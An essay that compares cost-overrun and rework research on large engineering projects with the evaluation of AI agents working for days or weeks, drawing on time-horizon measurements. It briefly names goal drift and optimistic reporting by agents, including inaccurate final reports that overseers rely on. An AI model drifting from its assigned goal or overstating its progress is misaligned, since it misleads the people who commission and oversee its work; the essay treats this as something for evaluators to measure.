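# What large engineering project failures suggest about evaluating long-horizon AI agents

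## Large projects, long-running AI agents and the case for comparing them

Megaprojects are very large, complex projects, such as high-speed railways, airports and particle accelerators. AI agents are language models that pursue a task through many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a browser. Researchers have studied megaprojects for decades and have a long record of how they go wrong. The record on agents is much shorter, and companies have only recently begun to let them work for days on their own. The methods for testing agents were developed for jobs that take a person minutes or hours, so there are few precedents within AI for testing them on weeks of work. Large engineering projects are an obvious place to look for some, though it is less clear how much of what happens in them applies to agents.

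### Projects, baselines and overruns

*What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) puts the usual threshold for a megaproject at a billion US dollars. These projects take many years to build, involve many public and private parties and affect millions of people. By Flyvbjerg's count, nine in ten cost more than planned.

A baseline is the budget, schedule and scope that a project's owners fix at a stated moment, and an overrun is the percentage by which the actual cost or time exceeds it. The size of the overrun depends on when the baseline was set. If a government approves a bridge at $2 billion and pays $3 billion, the overrun is 50%. If officials had raised the budget to $2.5 billion halfway through and an auditor measured from there, the overrun would be 20%. A bridge that opens on budget but with two lanes instead of the planned four has also missed its baseline,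 because its scope was cut.

An agent's closest equivalent to a project baseline is the instruction it receives at the start, together with any limit on time or spending. If an evaluator lets the agent restate the task along the way, the evaluator has the same problem as an auditor reviewing a project whose baseline has been revised.

### Agents, runs and scores

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. Some harnesses also let an agent start other agents, called subagents, that each do part of the job and return a result. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final report.

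Any test of an agent is a test of the model and the harness together. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from better harnesses rather than better models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks before the main test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

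Most tests work like an exam with a fixed answer key. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes the standard benchmark as a set of tasks that an AI system attempts, scored by how many it gets right. A program usually does the marking, for example by checking whether the repaired code passes its tests or whether the output file holds the right numbers. Some tasks yield a score between 0 and 1, which evaluators can turn into a pass or a fail by setting a threshold. METR gives each agent six independent runs at every task, and its staff then review suspicious passes for cheating.

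This kind of scoring takes little effort and leaves little room for argument, but it records only the outcome of a run. An agent that misread the instruction in the first minute gets the same zero as one that made a single mistake in the last minute.

### The time horizon

It is also hard to track progress over several years by counting passes, because models go from failing nearly every task on a benchmark to passing nearly every one, and the benchmark can then no longer measure improvement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using the time a task takes a person as a common scale. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest asked which of four files was most likely to contain a password. One of the longest, at eight hours, asked for custom graphics-chip code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty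 times faster. Skilled professionals were timed on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is generally the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person.

For each agent, the researchers then fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to human time. In its simplest form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

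where t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. The best models of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

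A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take people eight hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, the agent passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

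METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached about one human working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that rate held, two more doublings would bring a month of human work into range by the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would reach that level between late 2028 and early 2031.

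These figures are uncertain because very long tasks are few, and evaluators often have to guess the human time for them instead of measuring it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) made this point about Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, though their human times are estimates.

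The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were off by as much as individual people differ. Even the growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending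 the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that no program can mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although this is somewhat at odds with the judgment that no design was useful. Models probably lag on such work because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by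 trial and error against a score, works well where a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction.

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest a similar gap in everyday work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees internally. That ratio deserves some caution because Naam converted the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using measured ones. But his broader complaint seems right,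 since tests that need a mechanical pass or fail favour clearly defined tasks, and much real work is not clearly defined.

### What changes when the work takes weeks

There are reasons to doubt that it is enough to treat a month-long task as a point further along the same curve.

One is that the steps depend on each other. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. Its model of a long task is the debugging of a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A decision from the second day of a month's work may be the foundation for everything in the fourth week. If it was wrong, the later work can be competent at every step and still be worthless. (How fast the odds of success fall as steps accumulate is a question for the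 benchmark evidence.)

Existing tasks mostly leave this out, reasonably, because evaluators want tasks that are fair to someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. They also found that, on a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors unfamiliar with the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. In a month-long run, an agent starts with as little context as a contractor and has to learn the project as well as a maintainer, relying on notes and code it wrote itself. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because all its tasks are self-contained while most human work of that length requires collaboration.

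Longer runs are also harder to supervise. A person can read through an hour's run, or at least sample it. Over several weeks, an agent may take far more actions than anyone has time to read, especially if it uses subagents. People will check on it only occasionally, and in practice they will rely on what it tells them.

An agent's final report matters more after a long project than in a short test. When a program marks the result, the agent can claim anything in its closing message without affecting the score. But after weeks of work on something no program can fully mark, such as a new software system or a research finding, the report may be the main account of which parts work, which checks the agent ran and what it left out. A wrong statement in the report is then a failure in itself, and a serious one if the reader acts on it.

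Data on long tasks is also slow to collect. The 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original time horizon would cover about 16 attempts at a task that takes four working weeks. Evaluators will have few long runs and even fewer human attempts to compare them with, so recording only a pass or fail for each run would discard most of what they could learn from it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

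### A test for the comparison

Megaprojects and long-running agent tasks both last long enough for early choices to constrain later ones. In both, the people paying for the work cannot inspect every part of it and learn how it is going largely from those doing it. These similarities are a reason to take the comparison seriously, but surface resemblance is a weak guide to what will go wrong, because a late railway and a failed agent run can look alike and have quite different causes. A project failure is therefore worth measuring in agents only if the mechanism behind it can also operate in agents.

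Some causes of failure in megaprojects do not seem to apply to AI agents. Flyvbjerg lists rent-seeking, the scramble for a share of a large budget, among the reasons megaprojects perform badly, and describes politicians' taste for monuments as one of the forces that make such projects grow. An agent has no obvious equivalent of a contractor's profit or a minister's legacy. It may still run over its budget, but the rent-seeking that inflates the cost of a railway is no reason to expect that.

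Other entries on Flyvbjerg's list have more to do with the work being long and complicated. Scope and ambition change along the way, budgets don't account for complexity and unplanned events, and misinformation about cost and schedule undermines the project. These problems, at least, could have counterparts in an agent's run.

"Could" is a deliberately low bar. A failure that meets it belongs in the evaluation, which then has to measure whether the failure occurs and how often. Agents may well also fail in ways that no engineering project has, and the project record can't be used to identify those failures.

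Three mechanisms may contribute to failures in both large projects and long-running AI agents. Goal drift is an agent's unauthorised departure from its assigned objective. Compounding errors are mistakes that stay hidden while later work builds on them. Optimistic reporting is describing progress more favourably than the work supports, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

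## Statistics on thousands of finished projects

The most direct way to study how projects fail is to collect finished ones and compare what each cost with what its owners expected. Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford has done this with various colleagues for more than two decades, and they have compiled the largest datasets. Their work is good evidence of how often projects miss their targets and by how much, but weaker evidence of why, which researchers still dispute.

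### From railways to every kind of project

Flyvbjerg's first large dataset, from 2002, held 258 transport projects in 20 countries. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports average overruns of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. These figures exclude inflation and are measured against the budget at the decision to build. Cost estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data span. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) adds that 86% of the projects went over budget and that the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%.

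The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects, from home-grown software to nuclear power stations. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner drew on it for their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. The book's best-known statistic is that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. The strategy+business review *Why do large projects go over budget?* repeats this figure.

That number is higher than the share of projects that went over budget. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares costs on a like-for-like basis for the 11,011 projects where that was possible, and 5,596 of them, or 51%, went over budget. Part of the gap must come from projects that were late but not over budget. The mix of projects also matters, because almost half of the 11,011 are IT projects, which usually meet their budgets. The table shows a selection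 of the 23 project types in that comparison.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share with overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

### What the average hides

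IT projects and hydroelectric dams have nearly the same mean cost overrun, but dams are twice as likely to exceed their budgets by more than 50%. The IT projects that pass that threshold must therefore exceed their budgets by much more than the dams do. According to strategy+business, 18% of IT projects have overruns above 50%, and their average overrun is 447%.

To see how this affects the mean, take 100 IT projects, each with a budget of $1 million. Eighteen of them overrun by an average of $4.47 million, or about $80 million in total. If the other 82 came in exactly on budget, the mean overrun would be about 80%. The mean for IT in the table is 73%, so those 82 must have come in under budget, by about 9% on average. Someone who knew only the mean would expect a typical IT project to cost 73% more than planned, which is true of almost none of them.

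An earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects shows the same pattern. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports a mean cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five-sixths again finished somewhat under budget on average.

Nuclear power projects fail differently from IT projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports that only 3% of nuclear power projects came in on or under budget. For IT the share is about 59%, according to Percival's summary of a recent paper from Flyvbjerg's group. The owner of a future nuclear plant should expect a large overrun, while the owner of an IT project should expect to finish near the budget, with a modest chance of ruin. A single average can't distinguish these two situations, which call for different precautions.

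### A power law for IT overruns

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of the IT pattern. It covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from companies. The researchers approached 367 companies and 29 agreed to take part, some of them consultancies with records from many clients. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 projects.

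The median project finished exactly on budget, and overruns and underruns were about equally common. The mean cost was 1.8 times the budget. The most extreme case was a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors then looked for a curve that fits the projects with the worst overruns. If x is actual cost divided by estimated cost, the best fit for projects that cost more than twice their budget was

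p(x) = 0.65 (x/2)^(−2.3)

where p(x) is the probability density, which sets how common each cost ratio is among these projects. This is a power law, and 2.3 is its exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, with more of the extreme cases. From the density it follows that the share of these projects exceeding any higher ratio x is

P(X > x) = (x/2)^(−1.3)

Under this power law, about 41% of the projects that cost more than double their budget cost more than four times their budget, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times. The proportion stays the same with each further doubling, so about one in 20 of the projects that cost more than double their budget cost more than 20 times their budget. With a bell curve, the proportion would fall sharply with each doubling, and an overrun that large would be practically impossible.

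An exponent between 2 and 3 also implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. In practice, the standard deviation of a sample never settles down as projects are added, because there is eventually another one extreme enough to change it. The largest overrun in a sample of n projects grows roughly as n^0.77, so with ten times as many projects, the worst overrun should be about six times as large. A small sample will therefore usually look safer than the population it came from.

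The fat tail seems to be real. A lognormal curve, which is also skewed but usually has a thinner tail, fitted the data worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails for small, medium and large projects, which suggests that the extremes don't come only from tiny projects like the $1,500 one, where a modest sum produces an enormous ratio. They also found similar tails in both government and company data.

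How fat the tail is remains less certain. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* that IT is the only one of 23 project types for which even the mean is infinite. Percival reports their tail parameter as 0.92. The 2026 paper defines this parameter as one less than the 2022 exponent, which makes the comparable 2022 figure 1.3, so the newer estimate implies a much fatter tail. The result depends partly on where the fit begins. When the researchers fitted only projects in the 2022 data above certain cut-offs between about seven and 19 times their budgets, the exponent fell below 2, which also implies an infinite mean. An infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve, since no real project can cost an infinite amount. In practice, it means a sample average may keep rising as more projects are added.

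### One fault that sets off others

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. If the parts were independent, a problem in one would add only the cost of fixing that part. When other parts rely on it, they may need changes too, and so may the parts that rely on those. The researchers borrow the idea from a model of forest fires, in which lightning strikes one clump of trees and the damage depends on how many other clumps are connected to it.

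They tested the idea in a computer simulation. Each simulated project had 300 components, roughly the number of applications that an earlier study had counted in one bank's investment division. Every component cost one unit to build, so a project without problems cost 300 units. Of the components, 148 had no dependants, 150 had between one and five, and two hubs had 25 and 75.

In each run, one randomly chosen component overran by a random amount of up to 280 units. The same overrun then passed to every component that depended on the first, directly or indirectly. A fault that stayed in one component could raise the project's cost from 300 units to at most 580, slightly less than double, so any larger increase required the fault to spread to other components.

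After 5,000 runs, the upper tail of the simulated costs fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. The sizes of the individual faults had no fat tail, since every size up to the maximum was equally likely. So connections between components can turn ordinary faults into extreme overruns, even without incompetent managers or dishonest budgets.

The simulation shows only that the mechanism could produce such a tail. The simulated power law begins at nearly 29 times the budget, a level very few real projects reach, whereas the real one begins at twice the budget. The statistical test narrowly failed to reject the power law (p = 0.07). The researchers also built the two hubs into the simulation, following earlier findings about real IT systems, and assumed that an overrun passes on at full strength. The project data can't show whether this mechanism caused the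 real tail, because they record each project's total cost and not when or where the overruns arose.

If connections are the problem, projects made of many separate, repeated units should have thinner tails. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report such a pattern in the 2026 comparison. Solar farms, wind farms, pipelines and transmission lines, which they class as modular, had a mean overrun of 12%, against 54% for everything else. A solar farm clearly has more interchangeable parts than a nuclear reactor, but they had no way to measure modularity, and the four types they chose have the lowest overruns in their table. The difference is weak support for the theory because the projects were grouped by their results.

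This mechanism matters for agents because it needs nothing specifically human. Software that an agent builds over a month will have hubs too.

### Optimism, deception or ordinary error

Interdependence may explain why a few overruns are enormous, but not why most railways cost more than planned. Flyvbjerg sorts explanations for that into three groups. The technical explanations are poor data, imperfect methods and honest mistakes about an uncertain future. The psychological explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast from a best-case scenario for the task at hand and neglect how similar tasks turned out. The political-economic explanation is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to get their project approved ahead of its rivals.

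Flyvbjerg rejects the technical explanations for two main reasons. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost about equally often, but the errors in the transport data fall overwhelmingly on one side. Forecasters who make honest errors should also learn from them, yet 70 years of experience brought no improvement.

The evidence of deception comes largely from interviews. The planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to forecasters who said they had to "revise" their numbers until their superiors were satisfied. One had repeatedly raised the passenger figures and lowered the costs for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician blamed the planner's forecast. Flyvbjerg's team later heard similar accounts. The interviews establish that deliberate understatement happens but can't show what share of overruns it causes.

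In 2018, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this body of work as "myths" and "fake news". They argued that costs rise mainly because projects are complex and their scope changes after approval, and that no evidence supported the claims of delusion and deception. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied just as fiercely. They accept that scope changes and complexity raise costs but deny that these are the root cause. Experienced planners know that scope tends to grow and that ground conditions can differ from what was expected, so Flyvbjerg's side blames the budgeting when planners repeatedly fail to allow for these risks.

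The two sides disagree partly about what to call a cause. Both could agree that a tunnel was finished late after the engineers hit bad rock that the budget had not allowed for, and still disagree about whether to blame the rock or the budget.

Flyvbjerg's side overstates its case. Cost estimates can err mostly in one direction without bias, because surprises during construction add cost far more often than they remove it. Overruns could also arise without any dishonesty if governments choose the projects that look cheapest, since they will tend to pick those whose costs someone has underestimated by accident. The 2022 IT data also fit the bias theory poorly. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, as Flyvbjerg's side says they should be if errors are honest, and the proposed cause of the extreme cases was complexity. Bias may well be the main problem for railways and a smaller one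 for software.

The psychological evidence is also limited, as Flyvbjerg acknowledges. Most experiments on optimism used simple tasks outside professional settings, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to people who estimate costs for a living.

Some of these explanations are more relevant to agents than others. Rent-seeking and strategic misrepresentation to win funding have no obvious counterpart in agents. Over-optimistic forecasts could occur in any system that has to estimate its own work, and a later section covers direct evidence on agents' time forecasts. Ordinary errors that spread through dependent work seem even more likely.

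### The fight over baselines and samples

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected to how Flyvbjerg's group measured overruns. They preferred to start from the budget at the signing of the construction contract, and argued that starting from the decision to build inflates the results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply convincingly that each baseline answers a different question. The contract budget is right for judging the contractor, while the budget at the decision to build is right for judging whether the people who approved the project knew what they were buying. Years can pass between the two, and much of the overrun often happens in that time.

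The dispute over the sample is more evenly balanced. The critics said that 258 projects were too few and that the sample should have had 383. The reply is right that the required size barely depends on how many projects exist in the world, but it goes too far in claiming that any sample size will do once a result is statistically significant. A small p-value shows that chance alone is unlikely to explain the overruns in the sample, but not that the sample resembles other projects. Flyvbjerg's group agrees that the sample is probably unrepresentative, because it includes only projects with good records. They argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that well-documented projects are also better managed, so the true overruns are probably worse.

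Flyvbjerg's group also says that its later datasets replicate the 2002 findings, but those datasets include the original projects. Independent work is a better check. In 2012, Love and colleagues, who are among the critics, found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even though they measured from the later baseline, which tends to give smaller overruns.

Another Australian study, by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, shows how much decisions about data can affect measured overruns. In 51 projects that its researchers checked by hand, 65% went over budget and the average overrun was 52%. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, only 34% went over budget and the average overrun was 24%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the Grattan researchers had removed 56 projects from the larger set because their overruns were higher than any in the smaller one. The Grattan researchers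 also assumed that the 68% of projects with missing early cost figures had no early overrun. Both choices lowered the measured overruns, though each may have seemed like sensible data cleaning. Removing the 56 projects also excluded the extreme overruns that cause most of the damage.

### Forecasting from other projects

If planners neglect how similar projects turned out, one remedy is to make them start with those outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in 1979, and Flyvbjerg developed it for large projects as reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects comparable finished projects, measures the distribution of their overruns from a common baseline, and raises the new estimate enough to give the client the certainty they want. If the client accepts an even chance of an overrun, the forecaster adds the median past overrun, but if the client wants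 to be 80% sure of avoiding one, the forecaster adds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within.

The table above gives a rough estimate of how likely a budget is to be enough. Suppose a project's planners estimate its cost at $100 million and its owner sets aside $150 million. If future overruns resemble past ones, that budget will be enough about 90% of the time for a road, 82% for an IT project, 73% for a railway and 45% for a nuclear power station.

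The IT figure also shows a limit of the method. A percentile gives the odds of going over the budget, but in a fat-tailed field it indicates very little about how far over. An owner with a budget of $150 million would have an 82% chance of staying within it, but in the other 18% of cases the final cost would be around $547 million, based on the 447% average overrun.

The evidence that the method improves forecasts is encouraging. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count a dozen independent evaluations in its favour. One of these, by Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), used data from real construction projects and found that the method gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. Flyvbjerg's group developed the method and has applied it for clients, so it has a stake in the outcome. The group's claim that planners will on average do better with these odds than with "anything else you can think up" goes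 further than this evidence.

The critics pointed to the Edinburgh tram, which cost more than a reference class forecast had allowed for. The forecast had an 80% chance of holding, so a single miss proves little, as noted in the reply. The same is true of a single success, so a fair test needs many forecasts made at 80% certainty, about four in five of which should hold.

The method is harder to use when nothing comparable exists. No fusion power plant has been finished, so the British STEP programme uses a mixed reference class of fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) describes a similar case, nuclear decommissioning in Sweden. Flyvbjerg had assumed that road and rail data were no use for such an unusual task, until a Swedish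 official proposed using them as a floor and revising the estimate as experience came in. The floor seems to have been reasonable, since the 16 finished decommissioning projects in the 2026 comparison had a mean overrun of 34%, slightly above the 28% in the original transport data.

Like the fusion planners, evaluators of weeks-long agent work have hardly any finished examples to compare against. They could start from the results of shorter runs and treat the problems found there as the minimum to expect.

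### Measuring agent runs with this in mind

The dispute over baselines suggests that evaluators should write down their baseline, including what counts as finished, before a run starts. If the agent draws up its own plan after a day of exploring, that plan can serve as a second baseline. Comparing the results with the plan shows how well the agent did what it intended, but an agent could do well on this measure by planning to do less. This comparison should therefore never replace the one with the original instruction, which shows whether the person who commissioned the work got what they asked for.

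Evaluators should also count every run they start. The 2022 IT study had to leave out cancelled projects, which were probably among the worst, because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. Evaluators have logs of their runs, so they should include one that crashed on the third day or used up its budget, even if they suspect the harness caused the problem. If there is a good reason to exclude a run, they can report the figures with and without it.

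It is not yet known whether agent failures have a fat tail. Until then, it would be unwise to summarise long runs by a mean and a standard deviation. Reporting the median, the share of runs beyond a threshold chosen in advance, and a full account of the worst run would lose much less information. However, observing rare failures at all takes more runs than most evaluators now do.

Spending limits can hide what an agent's task would have cost to finish. A railway that runs out of money usually gets more, so its final cost eventually appears in the records, but an agent stops when it reaches its limit. If ten runs out of 50 stop at a limit of $1,000, the average cost will understate what it would have taken to finish all 50. Evaluators should report those ten as unfinished and record how much verified work each had produced, or let a few of them continue to find out how much more they needed.

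## Simulation models of how undetected errors build up

Cost totals can't show how errors spread, so some researchers have built simulations that track the work itself, including work that everyone believes is finished but contains errors. The first influential simulation came out of a legal dispute over warships.

### A claim against the US Navy

In the 1970s Ingalls Shipbuilding, a division of Litton Industries, was building five helicopter assault ships and 30 destroyers for the US Navy, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Costs rose far above plan, and Ingalls claimed $500 million from the Navy, arguing that the Navy's delays and design changes had disrupted its work. A shipyard can easily price a changed drawing, but disruption is harder to price because one change can force crews to redo other work months later in another part of the ship.

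Kenneth Cooper, a management consultant, led the development of a computer model to estimate that cost. The work began in 1976, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute*. The modellers reproduced the history of the two programmes and then asked what would have happened without the Navy's actions. In June 1978 the Navy agreed out of court to pay $447 million. *Naval Ship Production* (Cooper, 1980) attributes at least $200–300 million of that to the model.

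### The rework cycle

Cooper named the core of the model the "rework cycle" in three 1993 articles that share that title. In the first, Cooper (1993) complained that standard planning tools treat every task as to do, in progress or done. They have no category for work that someone will have to redo, although in the more than 60 projects he had analysed, rework could account for most of the effort.

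Cooper's second article describes the cycle as a set of pools with work flowing between them. All tasks start in the pool of work to do. When someone completes a task correctly, it moves to work really done. If the task contains an error that nobody has noticed, it moves to undiscovered rework, where it is still counted as finished. Eventually a test fails or a colleague tries to use the result, and the task moves to known rework. Someone then redoes it, possibly with a new error, so the same task can go through the cycle several times.

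Suppose a programmer writes a function that handles leap years wrongly and marks it as done, and a failed billing test reveals the error three weeks later. For those three weeks, the project's reported progress is too high, although nobody has lied or been unusually careless. Progress reports count such undiscovered rework as done because nobody can yet tell it apart from correct work.

### How much work the errors add

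Cooper defines quality as the share of work that will not need redoing. Call it q, and suppose a project has N tasks. The first pass takes N tasks' worth of effort and leaves N(1 − q) tasks wrong. If redoing a task takes as much effort as doing it the first time and is just as likely to go wrong, the second pass leaves N(1 − q)² tasks wrong, and so on. If people eventually find and fix every error, the total effort is

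N + N(1 − q) + N(1 − q)² + … = N/q

With 1,000 tasks and a quality of 0.7, the passes look like this:

| Pass | Tasks attempted | Tasks correct so far | Total effort so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 910 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 90 | 973 | 1,390 |
| 4 | 27 | 992 | 1,417 |
| All passes | | 1,000 | 1,429 |

If no errors surface before the end of the first pass, the team will report the project as 100% complete when it is 70% complete. It still needs 429 tasks' worth of work, which nobody has budgeted for.

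Some errors are never found. If checks catch only a share d of the errors on each pass, total effort falls to N/(1 − d(1 − q)). With d at 0.8, the same project takes 1,316 tasks' worth of work instead of 1,429, but the client receives 79 faulty tasks. Anyone comparing the two versions on effort alone would prefer the one with weaker checks.

### Quality and delay in real projects

Cooper's third article gives benchmarks from dozens of development projects, with quality ranging from 0.9 to below 0.1. Commercial software did best, needing at most 1.5 extra rounds of work, which implies a quality of 0.4 or better. The design of large construction projects needed 0.5 to 2.5 extra rounds, and electronic systems needed 1 to 9. Advanced military aerospace programmes typically needed at least 4, which implies a quality of 0.2 or lower.

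These figures are probably too pessimistic for projects in general. Cooper acknowledges that managers rarely call in consultants when a project is going smoothly, so his sample overrepresents troubled projects.

His method of estimating quality is easy to copy. If engineers issue 500 drawings as revision A and later have to reissue 350 of them as revision B, the quality of the revision A work was 1 − 350/500, or 0.3. This estimate is too high if some errors were never found, and too low if the client asked for some of the revisions.

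Cooper also estimated that errors typically stay hidden for between a quarter and three quarters of the planned length of the design work. Suppose a team plans to finish the 1,000 tasks in ten weeks, at 100 a week. With a quality of 0.7, it produces 30 faulty tasks a week. If each error takes two and a half weeks to surface, about 75 faulty tasks are hidden at any time, and reported progress is 7.5 percentage points too high. If each takes seven and a half weeks, the number of hidden faults grows to 225. At that point the team reports 75% completion but has really reached 52.5%.

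The gap can be much larger. One of Cooper's clients had a 1,000-person project that seemed to be between two thirds and three quarters complete. A year later, after another thousand staff-years of work, it seemed to have made no progress at all. The client called it the "Lost Year". In Cooper's diagnosis, real progress had doubled from about 30% to about 60% during that year while reported progress stayed at around 70%. People had been finding and correcting errors in work that the project had already counted as done. (The figures for real progress come from his model, so they are estimates and not the result of an inspection.)

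Finding errors sooner helps most when the quality of work is moderate. When quality is very high, there are few errors to find, and when it is very low, people also redo the work badly. When quality is that low, Cooper advises improving it before trying to find errors sooner.

### When later work builds on hidden errors

So far a slow discovery has delayed the corrections without adding to them. That changes when other tasks depend on the faulty one. Ford and Sterman (1999), in the working-paper version of *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, give the probability that a task needs rework as

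p = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

where p₁ is the chance of an error in the task itself and p₂ is the chance that it inherits one. If both are 0.3, the task has a 51% chance of needing rework. After a third stage with the same error rate and no checks in between, only 34% of the work is sound, even though people did 70% of it correctly at each stage.

Inherited errors also add to the total effort. Suppose each faulty task spoils s other tasks before anyone finds it. Each attempt at a task then leads, on average, to (1 − q)(1 + s) further attempts, and the total becomes

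N / (1 − (1 − q)(1 + s))

With a quality of 0.7, the 1,000 tasks take 1,429 tasks' worth of work if errors don't spread. If each hidden error spoils another task every ten weeks, a delay of two and a half weeks in finding errors makes s equal to 0.25 and raises the total to 1,600. If people make mistakes at the same rate but take seven and a half weeks to find them, the total rises to about 2,100.

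This formula has no finite answer once (1 − q)(1 + s) reaches 1. *Managing Tipping Point Dynamics in Single Development Projects* (Ford and Taylor, 2006) derives the same threshold for corrections that create new tasks. In its example, replacing a concrete column that has the wrong steel inside requires temporary supports for the beams above, which were not in the plan. Below the threshold, the backlog shrinks and the project finishes, but above it, corrections add work faster than the team completes it, so the backlog keeps growing.

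Schedule pressure can push a project over that threshold. In Ford and Taylor's model, the share of work that needs redoing rises as the time required exceeds the time left. If 30% of the work normally needs redoing and each correction creates 1.5 new tasks, (1 − q)(1 + s) is 0.75, and the project will finish but take four times the planned effort. If haste raises the share to 40%, (1 − q)(1 + s) reaches 1 and the backlog stops shrinking. Moving the deadline was one of the policies that prevented failure in their simulations.

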